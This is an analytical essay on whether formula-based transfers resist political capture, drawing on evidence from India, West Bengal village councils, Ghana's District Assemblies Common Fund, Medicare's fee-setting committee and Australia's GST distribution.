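Between 2018–19 and 2023–24, transfers outside the commission's awards grew from about 28% to 36% of everything the states and local governments received, so a study of the commission's awards alone covers a shrinking share of the money. The national government decides most of the transfers outside the awards according to its own policy and political aims. Their growth doesn't prove favouritism, because a ministry can distribute money fairly without a formula. *Fiscal Federalism and Redistributive Politics in India* (Sethia 2017) found that discretionary transfers responded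 to poverty as well as to a state's weight in the ruling coalition.

Khemani later reached a more cautious conclusion than in 2003. *The Political Economy of Equalization Transfers* (2007) argues that politics affects how money is distributed and used so strongly that designers of transfers can't avoid it. The two conclusions are compatible, because an independent commission may protect the money it controls while politicians may still decide how much money that is and what the states do with it.

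### When favouritism helps the poor

Local officials often know who needs help better than a distant government does, so removing their discretion can also mean losing useful knowledge. The best Indian evidence on this comes from *Clientelistic Politics and Pro-Poor Targeting* (Mookherjee and Nath, 2021), which examines whether a formula would have sent more anti-poverty benefits to poor households in rural West Bengal.

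In West Bengal, elected village councils, each covering 10 to 15 villages, hand out subsidised loans, housing grants, temporary jobs on public works and other benefits. District and block officials above them decide how much each council receives, with no published criteria. The councils then choose which households benefit.

Earlier work by Pranab Bardhan and colleagues, which Mookherjee and Nath build on, had shown that the officials above the councils used this freedom politically. In 2007 constituencies were redrawn, moving some councils into more closely contested seats in the state assembly. The researchers compared budget changes in those councils with changes in other councils. Where competition increased, councils run by the same party as the tier above received more money, and councils run by a rival party had their budgets cut severely. This happened with benefits for individual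 households but not with infrastructure. Changes in need are an unlikely explanation, since a new electoral boundary doesn't make a village richer or poorer.

Voters' behaviour fits the same account. After the 2011 state election, surveyors asked household heads to mark a sample ballot in private and put it in a locked box. Among poor households, a one-standard-deviation increase in private benefits was associated with a 3.6-point higher chance of voting for the party that ran the council. For better-off households the effect was a third as large and could easily have been due to chance. Local public goods such as roads had no detectable effect on how either group voted. When Mookherjee and Nath used benefits elsewhere in the district to estimate the causal effect, the figure for poor households rose to 22 points. That method relied on a fairly weak statistical relationship, so the direction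 of the result is more reliable than its size.

If poor people's votes respond most to benefits, a politician who wants votes will give benefits to poor people. The household data, on about 2,400 households in 89 villages between 1998 and 2008, support this. The three signs of poverty used in the study are owning no farmland, having a household head with no schooling, and belonging to one of the castes or tribes that Indian law recognises as disadvantaged. Households with all three signs ("ultra-poor") made up 8.5% of the sample but received 18.4% of the jobs. Households with two ("moderately poor") made up 27.6% and received 35.9%. Councils with more poor households also received larger budgets.

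The same councils distributed farm supplies very differently. Households with none of the three signs were about a quarter of the sample but received 43% of the subsidised seed and fertiliser kits. That may have been sensible, because a landless family has little use for seed, but councils could also have been appeasing landowners.

### What a formula would have changed

West Bengal's Third State Finance Commission had recommended a formula for grants to village councils. It gave half the weight to population and 9.8% to the disadvantaged castes and tribes. Female illiteracy, food insecurity and the number of people without steady work got 10% each. The formula split the remaining 10.2% equally between poor infrastructure and sparse population.

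To simulate the formula, Mookherjee and Nath first estimated from the survey how a council with a given budget divided benefits among richer and poorer households. They then replaced each council's actual budget with the one the formula would have given it, keeping the district's total the same. Finally, they predicted what each household would have received, assuming councils chose recipients as before.

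The predictions for the groups don't automatically add up to the council's new budget, and the results depend on the method used to correct this. One method scales every group's prediction up or down in proportion. Another keeps the predictions for households with any sign of poverty and gives the non-poor whatever is left. The table shows the resulting shares of jobs.

| | Ultra-poor | Moderately poor | Both groups |
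|---|---|---|---|
| Share of households | 8.5% | 27.6% | 36.1% |
| Jobs under actual budgets | 18.4% | 35.9% | 54.3% |
| Formula within districts, scaled in proportion | 19.1% | 36.3% | 55.4% |
| Formula within districts, remainder to the non-poor | 17.2% | 32.8% | 50.0% |
| Formula across the whole state, scaled in proportion | 15.6% | 34.2% | 49.9% |
| Best alternative weights within districts | 19.2% | 36.3% | 55.5% |

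Mookherjee and Nath conclude that the formula would have reduced the share going to the poor, though their figures are a little less clear. The two poorer groups lose about four points under two versions of the formula, but gain one point when it operates within districts and all groups are scaled in proportion. It is safer to conclude that the formula would have helped the poor very little at best, and might have noticeably reduced their share.

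Changing the weights would not have helped much either. Mookherjee and Nath tried 10,000 random sets of weights on the same village characteristics, and the best set for the ultra-poor raised their share of jobs by less than one percentage point. Even that gain may be overstated, because they chose the set using the same households on which they measured its effect. The obstacle was limited data. Across 56 councils, the characteristics in the formula explained only about 45% of the variation in the proportion of ultra-poor households, and about 65% for the moderately poor, so no set of weights could direct money to the poor villages that these characteristics missed.

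This probably explains much of the difference between West Bengal and the national results. The national government has reasonably good figures on the output of a large state, and its formula transfers favoured poorer states more than its other transfers did. The government of West Bengal had to estimate the poverty of small groups of villages from the census and from surveys too small to be reliable for any one village. It also couldn't send benefits straight to poor families, many of whom had no working bank account. Mexico's Progresa could apply its formula directly to families, so no local politician had to choose among them.

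Results elsewhere are similarly mixed. Mookherjee and Nath cite studies of grants in Brazil and drought relief in southern India in which switching to formulas seemed likely to bring larger gains than in West Bengal. They also cite a field experiment in Indonesia, by Vivi Alatas and colleagues, in which formulas based on household characteristics identified the poor only slightly better than local communities did. This result concerns choices within a village, where neighbours' knowledge should be most useful.

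A formula based on a census would also miss sudden changes, since census figures may be years old. When the rains fail, an official can send extra jobs to the villages that lost their crops. The West Bengal simulation doesn't measure this kind of help, so it could understate the value of discretion. It also leaves out some of the harm discretion can do. For example, politicians may neglect roads and schools because private benefits win more votes.

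### Poverty and favouritism are different tests

The West Bengal study does not show that a formula would have left favouritism in place, because the share of benefits going to the poor can stay the same whether or not officials favour their allies.

Suppose two councils have equal numbers of poor households and share 100 jobs, and each gives 54% of its jobs to the poor. If officials send 70 jobs to the allied council and 30 to the rival, poor households receive about 38 jobs in one and 16 in the other. If a formula sends 50 jobs to each council, poor households receive 27 in each. The formula has ended a large injustice between the two councils, but the statistic in the table, the share of all jobs that goes to the poor, is 54% in both cases. Mookherjee and Nath acknowledge this limit of the statistic and note that earlier research had already documented unfairness between areas.

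Their result also depended on how poor villages voted. They found no significant relationship between a council's poverty and either its political alliance or the closeness of the local contest. If poor villages had mostly elected the opposition, the severe cuts to rival councils would have fallen on the poor, and discretion would have looked much worse. A formula's mistakes come from its data and weights, so they don't fall on different people whenever a council changes hands. A government that expects political alliances to change might reasonably accept slightly worse targeting to avoid those shifts.

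### Why a clean formula can still be tilted

Most of this evidence concerns how officials distribute money under existing arrangements. The usual methods are poorly suited to showing whether someone biased those arrangements when they were designed. Arulampalam and colleagues reasonably exclude formula-based grants from their data because they want to study discretion, so their 16% can't be compared with a political effect inside the formulas.

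Singh and Vasishtha include the formula-based tax shares, but their statistical method mainly compares each state with itself in other years. Suppose a state's fair share is 100 million a year, a tilted weight raises it to 110 million, and ministers add another 2 million in years when the state is allied with the national government. The method will detect the 2 million because it varies from year to year, but will treat the 10 million as a permanent characteristic of the state. Comparing different states would pick up the 10 million, but would also mix it with every other lasting difference between them.

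Khemani's finding is somewhat more informative about how formulas are designed, because the Finance Commission reset its formulas several times during the period. If successive commissions had chosen weights to suit the ruling party's allies at the time, those allies should have received more, but they didn't. A bias towards states with some stable advantage, such as a large population, could still have persisted through every reset.

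Mookherjee and Nath's West Bengal simulation suggests a better test. They used random weights to find out how much a designer could help the poor. A researcher could use the same procedure to find out how much a designer could help councils allied with the ruling party, and then see where the official formula falls in that range. If the official weights gave allied councils more than nearly all the alternatives that helped the poor equally, the designers would need to explain their choice, even if officials had applied the formula perfectly.

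## Who chooses the criteria and weights, and whom do they favour?

Ghana has revised the formula for its main local grant almost every year, so researchers can compare the districts that gained from each revision with the districts that politicians most wanted to please.

### Ghana's yearly revisions

The District Assemblies Common Fund is the largest source of money for Ghana's local governments. Banful (2011), in *Do formula-based intergovernmental transfer mechanisms eliminate politically motivated targeting?*, examined how the fund divided its money from 1994 to 2005. Although one formula applied to every district, districts where the two main parties had been close in the last presidential election were allocated more money and received more. The formula changed in every year of the study except 1995, and according to IFPRI's summary, the changes tended to benefit these districts.

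An administrator proposes the formula and parliament votes on it. But the president appoints the administrator, who under the *District Assemblies Common Fund Act* (1993) must perform any other functions the president directs. Banful argues that this gives the president informal control over what parliament votes on and the means to reward or punish members for their votes. Members also have a practical reason to accept the proposed formula, because rejecting it could delay payments to their own districts. The constitution requires the money to be distributed under a formula that parliament has approved.

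A change in the weights can move a lot of money. One revision that Fumey (2017) lists raised the weight on equality (the base amount that every district receives) from 40% to 50% and sharply cut the weights on revenue effort and pressure on facilities. The table applies those weights to two invented districts, assuming a total of 110 districts, the number Ghana had in 1994.

| Criterion | Old weight | New weight | Rural district's share | City's share |
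|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 40% | 50% | 0.91% | 0.91% |
| Need | 40% | 45% | 1.10% | 0.60% |
| Revenue effort | 10% | 3% | 0.30% | 3.00% |
| Pressure on facilities | 10% | 2% | 0.30% | 3.00% |

The rural district's share of the fund rises from 0.86% to 0.96%, a gain of 12%, and the city's falls from 1.20% to 0.87%, a loss of 27%. An administrator could therefore help closely contested districts without naming them, provided they differed from other districts on these criteria. Four weights that must total 100% leave only three free choices, which gives the administrator limited control over how money is divided among 110 districts. But the indicators behind the criteria changed too, which gave the administrator more freedom. Brunnschweiler and Obeng note that the measures of revenue effort varied greatly over the years.

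Banful compared districts with themselves over time, so a lasting difference such as remoteness can't explain the result. Changes in need that coincided with close votes by chance could explain it, but this would have to happen repeatedly, under two different governing parties. Her explanation is more plausible, although she infers the president's intention from the pattern of payments.

### Later estimates for Ghana

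Later studies agree that politics affected grants in Ghana but disagree about who benefited. Using data on 167 districts from 1994 to 2014, Fumey and Egwaikhide (2019) found in *Redistributive politics* that swing districts received 5.2% more from the fund than districts aligned with the government, and that transfers rose by 8.4% in election years. *Intergovernmental fiscal transfers and tactical political maneuverings*, which covers the same districts and years, finds that aligned districts had a 2% advantage when the democracy was new and that swing districts had a 5% advantage later. Banful had found that swing districts already had an advantage in the early period.

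Both kinds of targeting may have happened at once in different places. *Political Economy of Intergovernmental Fiscal Transfers* (Fumey and Egwaikhide, 2018) estimates that aligned districts gained 3.5% in rural areas, while swing districts gained 6.4% in towns. *Politics and the geographic allocation of public funds in a semi-democracy* (André and Mesplé-Somps, 2011) examines public investment rather than the fund. It finds that districts supporting the government received less investment when the National Democratic Congress, one of the two main parties, was in power.

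Brunnschweiler and Obeng's close-election results also suggest that governments courted swing voters, but they cover all central grants up to 2018. These grants fell in election years and peaked in the middle of the term, whereas the fund rose in election years. Delays in releasing money may explain part of this. Their main estimate for the first half of a term implies that narrowly aligned districts received only about a third as much per head as narrowly unaligned ones. A formula that paid out a large part of the fund in equal amounts would be very hard to use to create such a wide gap, so either other grants account for some of it or the estimate is too high. The estimate is statistically weak, and it largely disappears when the comparison includes less closely fought districts. The effect was also weaker where the government had split districts up. The estimates of a few per cent are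 a more believable measure of the formula's own effect.

Ghana still revises the formula every year. Daily Guide's *Parliament Approves 2026 DACF Distribution Formula* reports that for 2026 parliament doubled the weight on equality, from 20% to 40%, and gave 53% to needs-based factors and 7% to pressure on services. The member for Takoradi complained that cities had lost out and warned that they might demand new administrative units. A large equal share makes such demands sensible, since a district that splits in two collects the base amount twice. A few months later the education group Eduwatch made the opposite complaint, that the formula gave more to well-equipped Adentan than to Nabdam, which lacks schools (Ghana News Agency, *Eduwatch calls for review of DACF allocation formula*, 2026). Without an agreed measure of need, neither complaint is evidence of capture.

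Even a fair division leaves open who decides how districts spend the money. In a Ghanaian parliamentary debate (Parliament of Ghana, 2026), the opposition's chief whip objected to ministry guidelines that set aside 25% of each district's money for markets under a government flagship programme and 20% for unfinished projects, saying that only parliament could set such percentages. The majority leader replied that parliament's job ended once it had divided the fund among the districts, and that guidelines would stop officials from wasting the money on travel and conferences. On that view, a minister can largely decide what districts build, even without the power to change how much each one receives.

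### India's new weight on economic output

Fumey and Egwaikhide recommend that an independent body propose Ghana's formula directly to parliament, and that the formula be revised only every five years. India's Finance Commission already works roughly like this, and Khemani found that its past awards did not favour the ruling party's allies. The commission's latest report still provoked an argument over whom the weights were meant to help.

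In its *Report for 2026-31*, the Sixteenth Finance Commission kept the states' share of the main pool of national taxes at 41% but changed how it is divided among them. Singh (2026) lists the old and new weights in *Report of the 16th Finance Commission for 2026-31*.

| Criterion | 2021–26 | 2026–31 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to GDP | – | 10% | +10 |
| Population | 15% | 17.5% | +2.5 |
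| Forest | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Income distance | 45% | 42.5% | −2.5 |
| Demographic performance | 12.5% | 10% | −2.5 |
| Tax effort | 2.5% | – | −2.5 |
| Area | 15% | 10% | −5 |

Income distance is the gap between a state's output per head and that of the richest large states, so poorer states get more money under it. The new criterion favours states with large economies. Because it uses the square root of each state's output, an economy 16 times the size of another counts only four times as much.

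Fourteen states gained and fourteen lost. The table shows the four largest changes in each direction, as shares of the states' pool.

| State | 2021–26 | 2026–31 | Change in share | Change in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnataka | 3.65% | 4.13% | +0.48 points | +13% |
| Kerala | 1.93% | 2.38% | +0.45 | +23% |
| Gujarat | 3.48% | 3.76% | +0.28 | +8% |
| Haryana | 1.09% | 1.36% | +0.27 | +25% |
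| Madhya Pradesh | 7.85% | 7.35% | −0.50 | −6% |
| Arunachal Pradesh | 1.76% | 1.35% | −0.41 | −23% |
| Uttar Pradesh | 17.94% | 17.62% | −0.32 | −2% |
| West Bengal | 7.52% | 7.22% | −0.30 | −4% |

Punjab, Andhra Pradesh, Assam and Maharashtra gained between 0.1 and 0.2 percentage points. Himachal Pradesh, Telangana, Mizoram, Jharkhand, Tamil Nadu and Uttarakhand gained less than that. Meghalaya, Bihar, Chhattisgarh, Odisha and Rajasthan lost between 0.1 and 0.15 points, while Manipur, Nagaland, Tripura, Sikkim and Goa lost less. In all, about 2.4% of the pool moved between states. *Finance Commission introduces new parameter of contribution of state-to-GDP in horizontal devolution* (Surabhi, 2026) reports that the government expects to share out 15.26 trillion rupees in 2026–27. Kerala's 0.45 points would be worth about 69 billion rupees of that.

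The commission calculated that newer data alone would have moved shares significantly, even under the old criteria and weights. It also changed several definitions, for example by counting open forest. EY's *GoI-state fiscal transfers* attributes lower shares for large poor states and several hill states to the new GDP criterion. For Arunachal Pradesh, which is large and thinly populated, the cut in the weight on area probably mattered at least as much.

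### Did the commission work backwards from the result?

By its own account, it did to some extent. It wanted to recognise states' contributions to growth but change their shares gradually, so it chose a weight that would bring "only a directional change without causing a drastic shift".

In a formula of this kind, choosing the weight of a new criterion amounts to choosing how much money it shifts between states. Suppose a state has 7% of the total on the new criterion and would have received 4% of the money under the criteria whose weights are cut to make room for it. Each percentage point of weight on the new criterion then brings the state an extra 0.03 points of the pool. A weight of 10% brings it 0.3 points, and the 50% that Telangana requested would bring 1.5 points. A commission that decides the other states should give up no more than 0.3 points to this state can divide 0.3 by 0.03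 to get a weight of 10%.

The criterion for demographic performance is a clearer case. The previous commission introduced it to compensate states with slow population growth, which had lost money when the formula switched from the 1971 census to the 2011 census. The new commission thought the reward had lost most of its justification and should eventually go, because India now had more reason to fear ageing than population growth. But every replacement it considered changed the states' shares too much, so it kept the criterion until 2031 and cut its weight from 12.5% to 10% of the pool.

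On a charitable reading, the new weight addresses a fair grievance. The eight large or rich states in the commission's top income group had 33.7% of the population in 2011 but have received only 21% to 24% of the pool since 2000. Karnataka received 92% of what it would have received under an equal division per head in 2015–20, but only 71% in 2021–26. Kerala fell from 89% to 69% over the same period. The new formula raises Karnataka to about 80% and Kerala to about 84%, which restores only part of what they had lost. Policy Circle's *16th Finance Commission* also points out that income distance still dominates the formula.

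On a less charitable reading, the commission first decided that richer states should get more and then found a criterion that would do it. Its report describes the purpose of favouring poorer states as equalising their ability to provide public services. The size of a state's economy doesn't measure how much help it needs for that, and if anything a richer state needs less. Chakraborty (2026) sees a risk of wider gaps between states. The states' submissions show that hardly any of them was choosing behind a veil of uncertainty. Haryana, one of the richest, wanted the weight on income distance cut to 15%, while Manipur, one of the poorest, wanted 55%. Kerala, whose population has grown slowly, asked for 22.5% on demographic performance. There were exceptions, such as Chhattisgarh, which is fairly poor but wanted the weight on income distance cut to 25%.

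Both readings of the method can be right, since a commission can choose a weight that produces a particular result to settle a reasonable complaint. Neither is evidence of partisan capture. When the commission reported, opposition parties governed Karnataka and Kerala, the two largest gainers. The Bharatiya Janata Party, which leads the national government, governed the three states that lost most, although it also governed Gujarat and Haryana, which gained. The national government had asked for a criterion that rewarded fiscal discipline, but the commission did not include one.

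The drawback of gradualism is that if each commission limits how far shares may move from those the previous commission set, the old shares become a hidden, heavily weighted criterion. Any unfairness in an earlier formula would then take decades to disappear, and nobody would have to defend it.

### How physicians set Medicare's relative prices

In both countries the people who write the formula are at least formally separate from those who receive the money. American physicians help to write the formula that pays them. Since 1992 Medicare has measured each service in relative value units, with separate amounts for the physician's work, the expenses of the practice and liability insurance. It adjusts each amount for local costs and multiplies the total by a conversion factor:

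payment = (work × *g*₁ + expenses × *g*₂ + insurance × *g*₃) × conversion factor,

where each *g* is a local cost adjustment. In 2014 the conversion factor was about $35.83, so a service worth three units in an area of average cost paid about $107.

Medicare sets the conversion factor to keep total spending within a budget, so physicians compete over how many units each service is worth. Suppose there are only two services, each worth two units and paying $70. If the first rises by 10% to 2.2 units, the conversion factor must fall from $35 to $33.33. The first service then pays $73.33 and the second $66.67. Physicians actually bill for thousands of services, so raising the units for one lowers the payment for each of the others only slightly.

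To set physician fees, Medicare needs to know how much effort each service takes. Physicians know this best, so Medicare takes advice from the Relative Value Scale Update Committee, which the American Medical Association convenes. *Why the Medicare physician fee schedule misvalues fee levels* reports that Medicare spends about $90 billion a year under the fee schedule and that specialty societies appoint 22 of the committee's 32 members. When a service comes up for review, the societies whose members perform it survey some of those members about the time and difficulty involved, then propose a value to the committee. The committee needs a two-thirds majority to approve the value, and Medicare has accepted about 90% of the committee's recommendations.

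Chan and Dickstein (2018), in *Industry Input in Policymaking*, tested whether the committee favours proposals from specialties whose interests resemble its members' own. They had records of 4,423 proposals from 1992 to 2013. For each specialty they calculated what share of its work each service made up. Two specialties with identical shares would gain or lose in the same proportion from any change in prices, so they have the same financial interests. The affiliation between specialties *s* and *t* is the distance between their shares, with a minus sign so that closer specialties score higher:

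*a*(*s*, *t*) = −√Σ(σ*ₛ* − σ*ₜ*)²,

where each σ is a specialty's share for one service and the sum runs over all services. A specialty that does 80% office visits and 20% surgery has an affiliation of −0.14 with one that does 70% and 30%, and −0.99 with one that does 10% and 90%. When several societies sponsored a proposal, Chan and Dickstein matched each committee member with the closest sponsor and then averaged across the members.

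They found that an increase of one standard deviation in affiliation raised the recommended value by 10%, and that moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of affiliation raised it by 17%. They compared proposals at the same meeting for services performed by a similar mix of specialties, so most of the remaining difference in affiliation came from which societies happened to sponsor a proposal. Sponsorship depends partly on mundane things, such as whether a society can spare the staff to run a survey. Features of a service that predict its price, such as the characteristics of its patients, were unrelated to the remaining difference in affiliation.

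However, sponsorship may not be entirely accidental. *Price-setting by Committee in Medicare*, an earlier version of the study by Chan and Dickstein, reports that specialties form coalitions to increase their affiliation with the committee. If they do so mainly for services that deserve higher fees, the 10% estimate is too high. But the coalitions also suggest that the societies know affiliation benefits them, which makes it harder to regard the bias as accidental.

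### What the bias costs and what it may buy

If every proposal had the same affiliation, about $1.9 billion a year of Medicare's spending would move from some services to others, including about $1.3 billion that would move between specialties. Emergency physicians, who use billing codes that few others share, would gain 17% in revenue, and infectious disease specialists would lose 5.8%. These figures are based on the assumptions that physicians would perform each service as often as before and that the bias affects practice expenses as much as work.

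Critics of the committee often say surgeons and other specialists who perform procedures have too many seats, at the expense of primary care. Chan and Dickstein found that internal medicine gains from affiliation, because many surgeons also earn much of their income from office visits. They calculated that if seats were proportional to the number of physicians in each specialty, internal medicine would have four seats instead of an average of 1.5, but its revenue would rise by less than 1%. Reallocating seats would therefore do little to reduce a bias that comes from widely shared interests.

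Medicare may still get information in return. A society can support its case with hard information, such as survey results, or with soft information that nobody can check, such as its opinion that one operation is more difficult than another. Chan and Dickstein's model predicts that a sympathetic committee will learn more soft information, because a society has less reason to exaggerate to people who share its interests. A sceptical committee should get more hard information, because nothing else will persuade it.

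The survey data support the second prediction fairly well. An increase of one standard deviation in affiliation was associated with a third fewer physicians surveyed per society. To test the first prediction, Chan and Dickstein looked at private insurers, which are free to ignore Medicare's prices. When a change in Medicare's price came from the committee, private prices moved by about 89% as much, compared with 30% to 40% for other changes. Private prices followed Medicare's slightly more closely when the proposal had high affiliation, which Chan and Dickstein take as a sign that those Medicare prices contained more information.

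This second result is weaker than the evidence of bias. Many of the other changes reflect things like shifts in where patients were treated, which an insurer has little reason to copy. The difference between proposals with high and low affiliation, which is the more relevant comparison, was small. Insurers also negotiate with the same physicians who benefit from the higher values. Biased experts may well bring useful information, but it is hard to tell from this result whether that information is worth a 10% distortion in prices.

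### How strong is the evidence of capture?

In all three cases, officials applied the formula as written, and the body that formally approved it had less influence than the one that proposed it. Medicare and India's government seldom depart from the recommendations they receive. The people proposing the weights could also work out who would gain from them before choosing. These conditions are enough to move the contest from individual payments to the formula, but they don't mean a narrow group won it.

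The Medicare case comes closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture. The law sets a fairly clear benchmark, that fees should reflect the resources a service requires, and Chan and Dickstein measured a departure from it in line with the committee's interests. The evidence of intent is weaker, since a committee member may overrate the difficulty of familiar work in good faith. It is also probably what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, because Medicare would still need someone to estimate effort if it abolished the committee. Because the budget is fixed, the losses fall mainly on other physicians rather than taxpayers.

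Ghana's formula gives better evidence of political motive, because the president had a reason to favour swing districts and the power to do it, and the revisions repeatedly favoured them. The size of the advantage is less certain, and later studies differ on who received it in the 1990s. If it was about 5%, the formula still limited politicians to a much smaller distortion than they might have managed with full discretion. In Kenya in the 1980s, before the country had a formula, the areas where President Moi was strongest had a third of the population but received at least 57% of the road budget each year.

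India's commission made the largest changes for individual recipients, raising Haryana's share by a quarter and cutting Arunachal Pradesh's by almost as much, yet it offers the weakest evidence of capture. It published its reasons and the states' demands, and the results did not follow party lines. A further test would be to check which states would have lost under the criteria it rejected for moving shares too far. If all kinds of states would have lost, the commission was probably being cautious, but if the losers would mostly have been a few influential states, its gradualism would look more like protection.

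## What happens when powerful recipients dislike the result?

A recipient who does badly under a formula can get a better result without a change to its weights. Politicians can add a floor, an exemption or a side payment, which is money paid outside the formula to someone who would otherwise object. The same experts still apply the same criteria, but the money is distributed differently. Australia made such a change in 2018 for its financially strongest state, and its federal government has since paid the other states billions of dollars to make up for what they lost.

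### How Australia shares its sales tax

The federal government collects a goods and services tax (GST) and passes the revenue to the states and territories ("states" from here on). It aims for equalisation, which means giving each state enough money to provide services of a similar standard. Every year the Commonwealth Grants Commission, a federal advisory body, compares what each state could raise from its own taxes with what its services would cost. It then recommends a "relativity" for each state, which is the state's GST per person as a proportion of the national average. A state with a relativity of 1.2 gets 20% more per person than the average.

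From the early 2000s, a mining boom made Western Australia the strongest state financially, mainly through iron ore royalties, and its relativity fell to record lows. The state complained, and in 2018 parliament changed the system. The Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, describes the changes in the executive summary of its 2026 review, reprinted in Fremantle Shipping News (2026). A new benchmark, phased in over six years, guarantees every state a relativity at least as high as that of New South Wales or Victoria, whichever is financially stronger. A separate floor sets the minimum relativity at 0.70 from 2022–23 and 0.75 from 2024–25. The federal government also added money to the pool.

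The other states feared they would pay for this, so the government promised them temporary "No Worse Off" payments to cover any loss. The table shows how these parts combine in an invented country with 100 billion to share, where a mining state has 10% of the people and a relativity of 0.2.

| | Mining state | Other states | Extra federal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full equalisation | 2 billion | 98 billion | – |
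| With a floor of 0.75 | 7.5 billion | 92.5 billion | – |
| With the floor and compensation | 7.5 billion | 98 billion | 5.5 billion |

The real figures are similar. Western Australia has about 11% of Australia's people. The state received 75% of an equal share per person in 2025–26, and would have received 18% without the changes, according to *Western Australia's submission to the 2026 Productivity Commission inquiry* (Government of Western Australia, 2026). The difference was worth about A$6 billion.

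Compensation changes who has a reason to object. Under Australia's guarantee, the losing states got their money back and federal taxpayers covered the cost, but each taxpayer paid too little to have a reason to organise against it. In a radio interview with ABC Perth in August 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dismissed the idea of a backlash from other states, saying that the federal government was paying. His assistant minister, Patrick Gorman, said in an interview published by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet that the guarantee supports every state in a way that is "seen to be fair".

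The payments have made the other states somewhat more patient but have not won their agreement. According to the Productivity Commission, every state except Western Australia opposed the changes in 2018, but parliament didn't need their approval. Tom Koutsantonis MP disputes part of this in *South Australia welcomes Productivity Commission’s interim report*, where he accuses South Australia's previous government of enthusiastically backing the changes. In 2026 the treasurer of New South Wales said that all but one of the states and territories wanted the system changed.

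### What the Productivity Commission found

The Productivity Commission's *GST distribution reforms* (2026), an interim report released on 14 August, found that the changes to GST distribution had achieved almost none of their objectives. They had cost the federal government almost A$23 billion up to 2024–25, more than four times the roughly A$5 billion projected. In 2018 the government had expected Western Australia to gain A$3.9 billion over that period and the other states to gain A$1.1 billion. Instead, Western Australia received nearly all the benefit, about A$22 billion according to InDaily's *‘No change’: Albanese stands firm on national GST deal* (2026).

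Before 2018 every state received enough GST to meet 100% of its assessed needs. In 2024–25 Western Australia received enough for 113% and the other states for 98%. No Worse Off payments of A$5.4 billion then raised the others to 100%. To give them the same financial capacity as Western Australia, the federal government would have had to pay another A$47 billion that year. The other states have about eight times as many people as Western Australia, so matching each billion it gains would cost about eight billion.

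The original estimate was so far out mainly because the government expected the mining boom to fade. If iron ore prices had fallen, Western Australia's relativity would have risen unaided towards its historical average, and the guarantees would have cost little. The size of Western Australia's gain was uncertain, but it was clear which state would gain, so this was not the kind of uncertainty that some constitutional theorists hope will keep rules fair. Several states doubted the forecast and insisted on compensation, which suggests that governments with money at stake examined the risk more carefully than the one offering the guarantees.

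The guarantee also left the federal government exposed to the price of iron ore. The payments cost about A$6 billion a year, and the Productivity Commission warned that higher prices or production could double this. The government had planned to end the payments in 2026–27 but has extended them to 2029–30. If they end then and the rest of the system stays, the other states will bear the cost. The Queensland Productivity Commission estimates that Queensland would have received A$6 billion less without the payments. Tasmania's treasurer, Abetz (2026), said his state could lose up to 15% of its GST revenue each year.

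The benchmark can also increase Western Australia's payments because of a disaster in another state. If a bushfire in New South Wales raises that state's costs, its relativity rises, as it should. But Western Australia's relativity is tied to the benchmark, so it rises too, at the expense of every other state. The Commonwealth Grants Commission's *WA Snapshot 2026* (2026) forecasts that Western Australia will receive about A$9.3 billion in 2026–27. At a relativity of 0.82, this implies that an equal share per person would be about A$11.3 billion. A fire that moved the benchmark from 0.82 to 0.84 would therefore bring Western Australia roughly A$230 million more.

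### Western Australia's reply

Western Australia disputes that it received a windfall. Its government points out that it still receives about A$2.5 billion a year less than it would under an equal division per person, and that no other state's share has ever fallen below 83%. It also argues, with good reason, that the old system punished states for developing their industries.

Suppose a state with a share *p* of the country's people has a share *m* of the base for some tax, and raises its rate to collect an extra *R*. In a simplified version of the Commonwealth Grants Commission's method, the state's assessed ability to raise revenue goes up by *mR*, but its share of what the country raises goes up by only *pR*. Its GST therefore falls by (*m* − *p*)*R*, and it keeps

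*R* − (*m* − *p*)*R* = (1 − *m* + *p*)*R*.

Western Australia has 11% of Australia's people and nearly all its iron ore. With *m* close to 1, it keeps about 11% of any extra royalties and loses the rest to the other states, which fits its own statement that almost 90% went elsewhere. It might have 12% of the payroll tax base, in which case it would keep 99% of the same amount raised from a payroll tax. So under the old system, the state could have come out ahead by replacing its royalties with a payroll tax that raised the same amount.

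The Productivity Commission calls this a dominant-state effect and accepts that it is a real problem, but found little evidence that the system had influenced state policies. Western Australia adds that the Grants Commission treated policies unevenly. Before Western Australia introduced a gold royalty in 1998, the Grants Commission reduced the state's funding because the state could have charged one. When Victoria banned onshore gas development from 2012 to 2021, the Grants Commission assessed Victoria as having no capacity to raise gas royalties, which increased Victoria's funding.

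The floor also looks like a strange remedy for errors in measuring states' needs. One argument for it is that nobody can measure those needs accurately, so it is prudent to limit how much any state can lose. The Grants Commission, for example, has used six significantly different methods for assessing mining revenue in eleven reviews. But by Western Australia's own figures, changes of method in the last seven reviews cost the state a cumulative A$79 per person, compared with A$3,875 in the Northern Territory. If measurement error justifies protection, the Northern Territory needs it most, and a floor of 0.75 does not help it because its relativity is several times higher.

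The state estimates that high iron ore prices have raised federal company tax revenue by three to four times as much as they have raised the cost of the guarantee. That may show that the federal government can afford the payments, but it is a weaker reason for making them, because the government would have received the tax without the 2018 changes. The state also cites modelling by the consultancy ACIL Allen, which found that the changes enabled A$22.8 billion of extra investment, spending and tax relief in Western Australia. Other states could presumably have invested the money too, so the figure should be compared with what they would have achieved.

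Western Australia's most awkward point for the Productivity Commission is that the commission itself recommended equalising to the average of all states in 2018. That would have given Western Australia A$1.1 billion more in 2025–26 than the arrangement parliament adopted. The commission now prefers something close to the system it wanted to replace in 2018. Experience since then may justify the change of mind, but it is now harder to treat full equalisation as a neutral benchmark and assume that any departure from it is a favour.

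### Why the deal is hard to undo

The Productivity Commission offered three options. It prefers a return to the old system, with the federal treasurer directing the Grants Commission to correct costly dominant-state effects. Its second choice is the old system plus direct payments to states that the government considers affected. At a minimum, it wants the government to remove the benchmark, keep the 0.75 floor and make the compensation permanent.

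In the Government of Western Australia's *Cook Labor Government ready to fight for WA's GST deal*, the state's treasurer answered that "our preference is none of the above" and put the loss at between A$1 billion and A$6 billion a year. The range is plausible, since cutting the relativity from 0.82 to 0.75 would cost the state about A$0.8 billion in GST, and cutting it to 0.24, the level the state expects under full equalisation, would cost about A$6.6 billion. The campaign page *GST Reforms WA* is less precise, giving a loss of around A$6 billion if the government adopts "any of the recommended changes".

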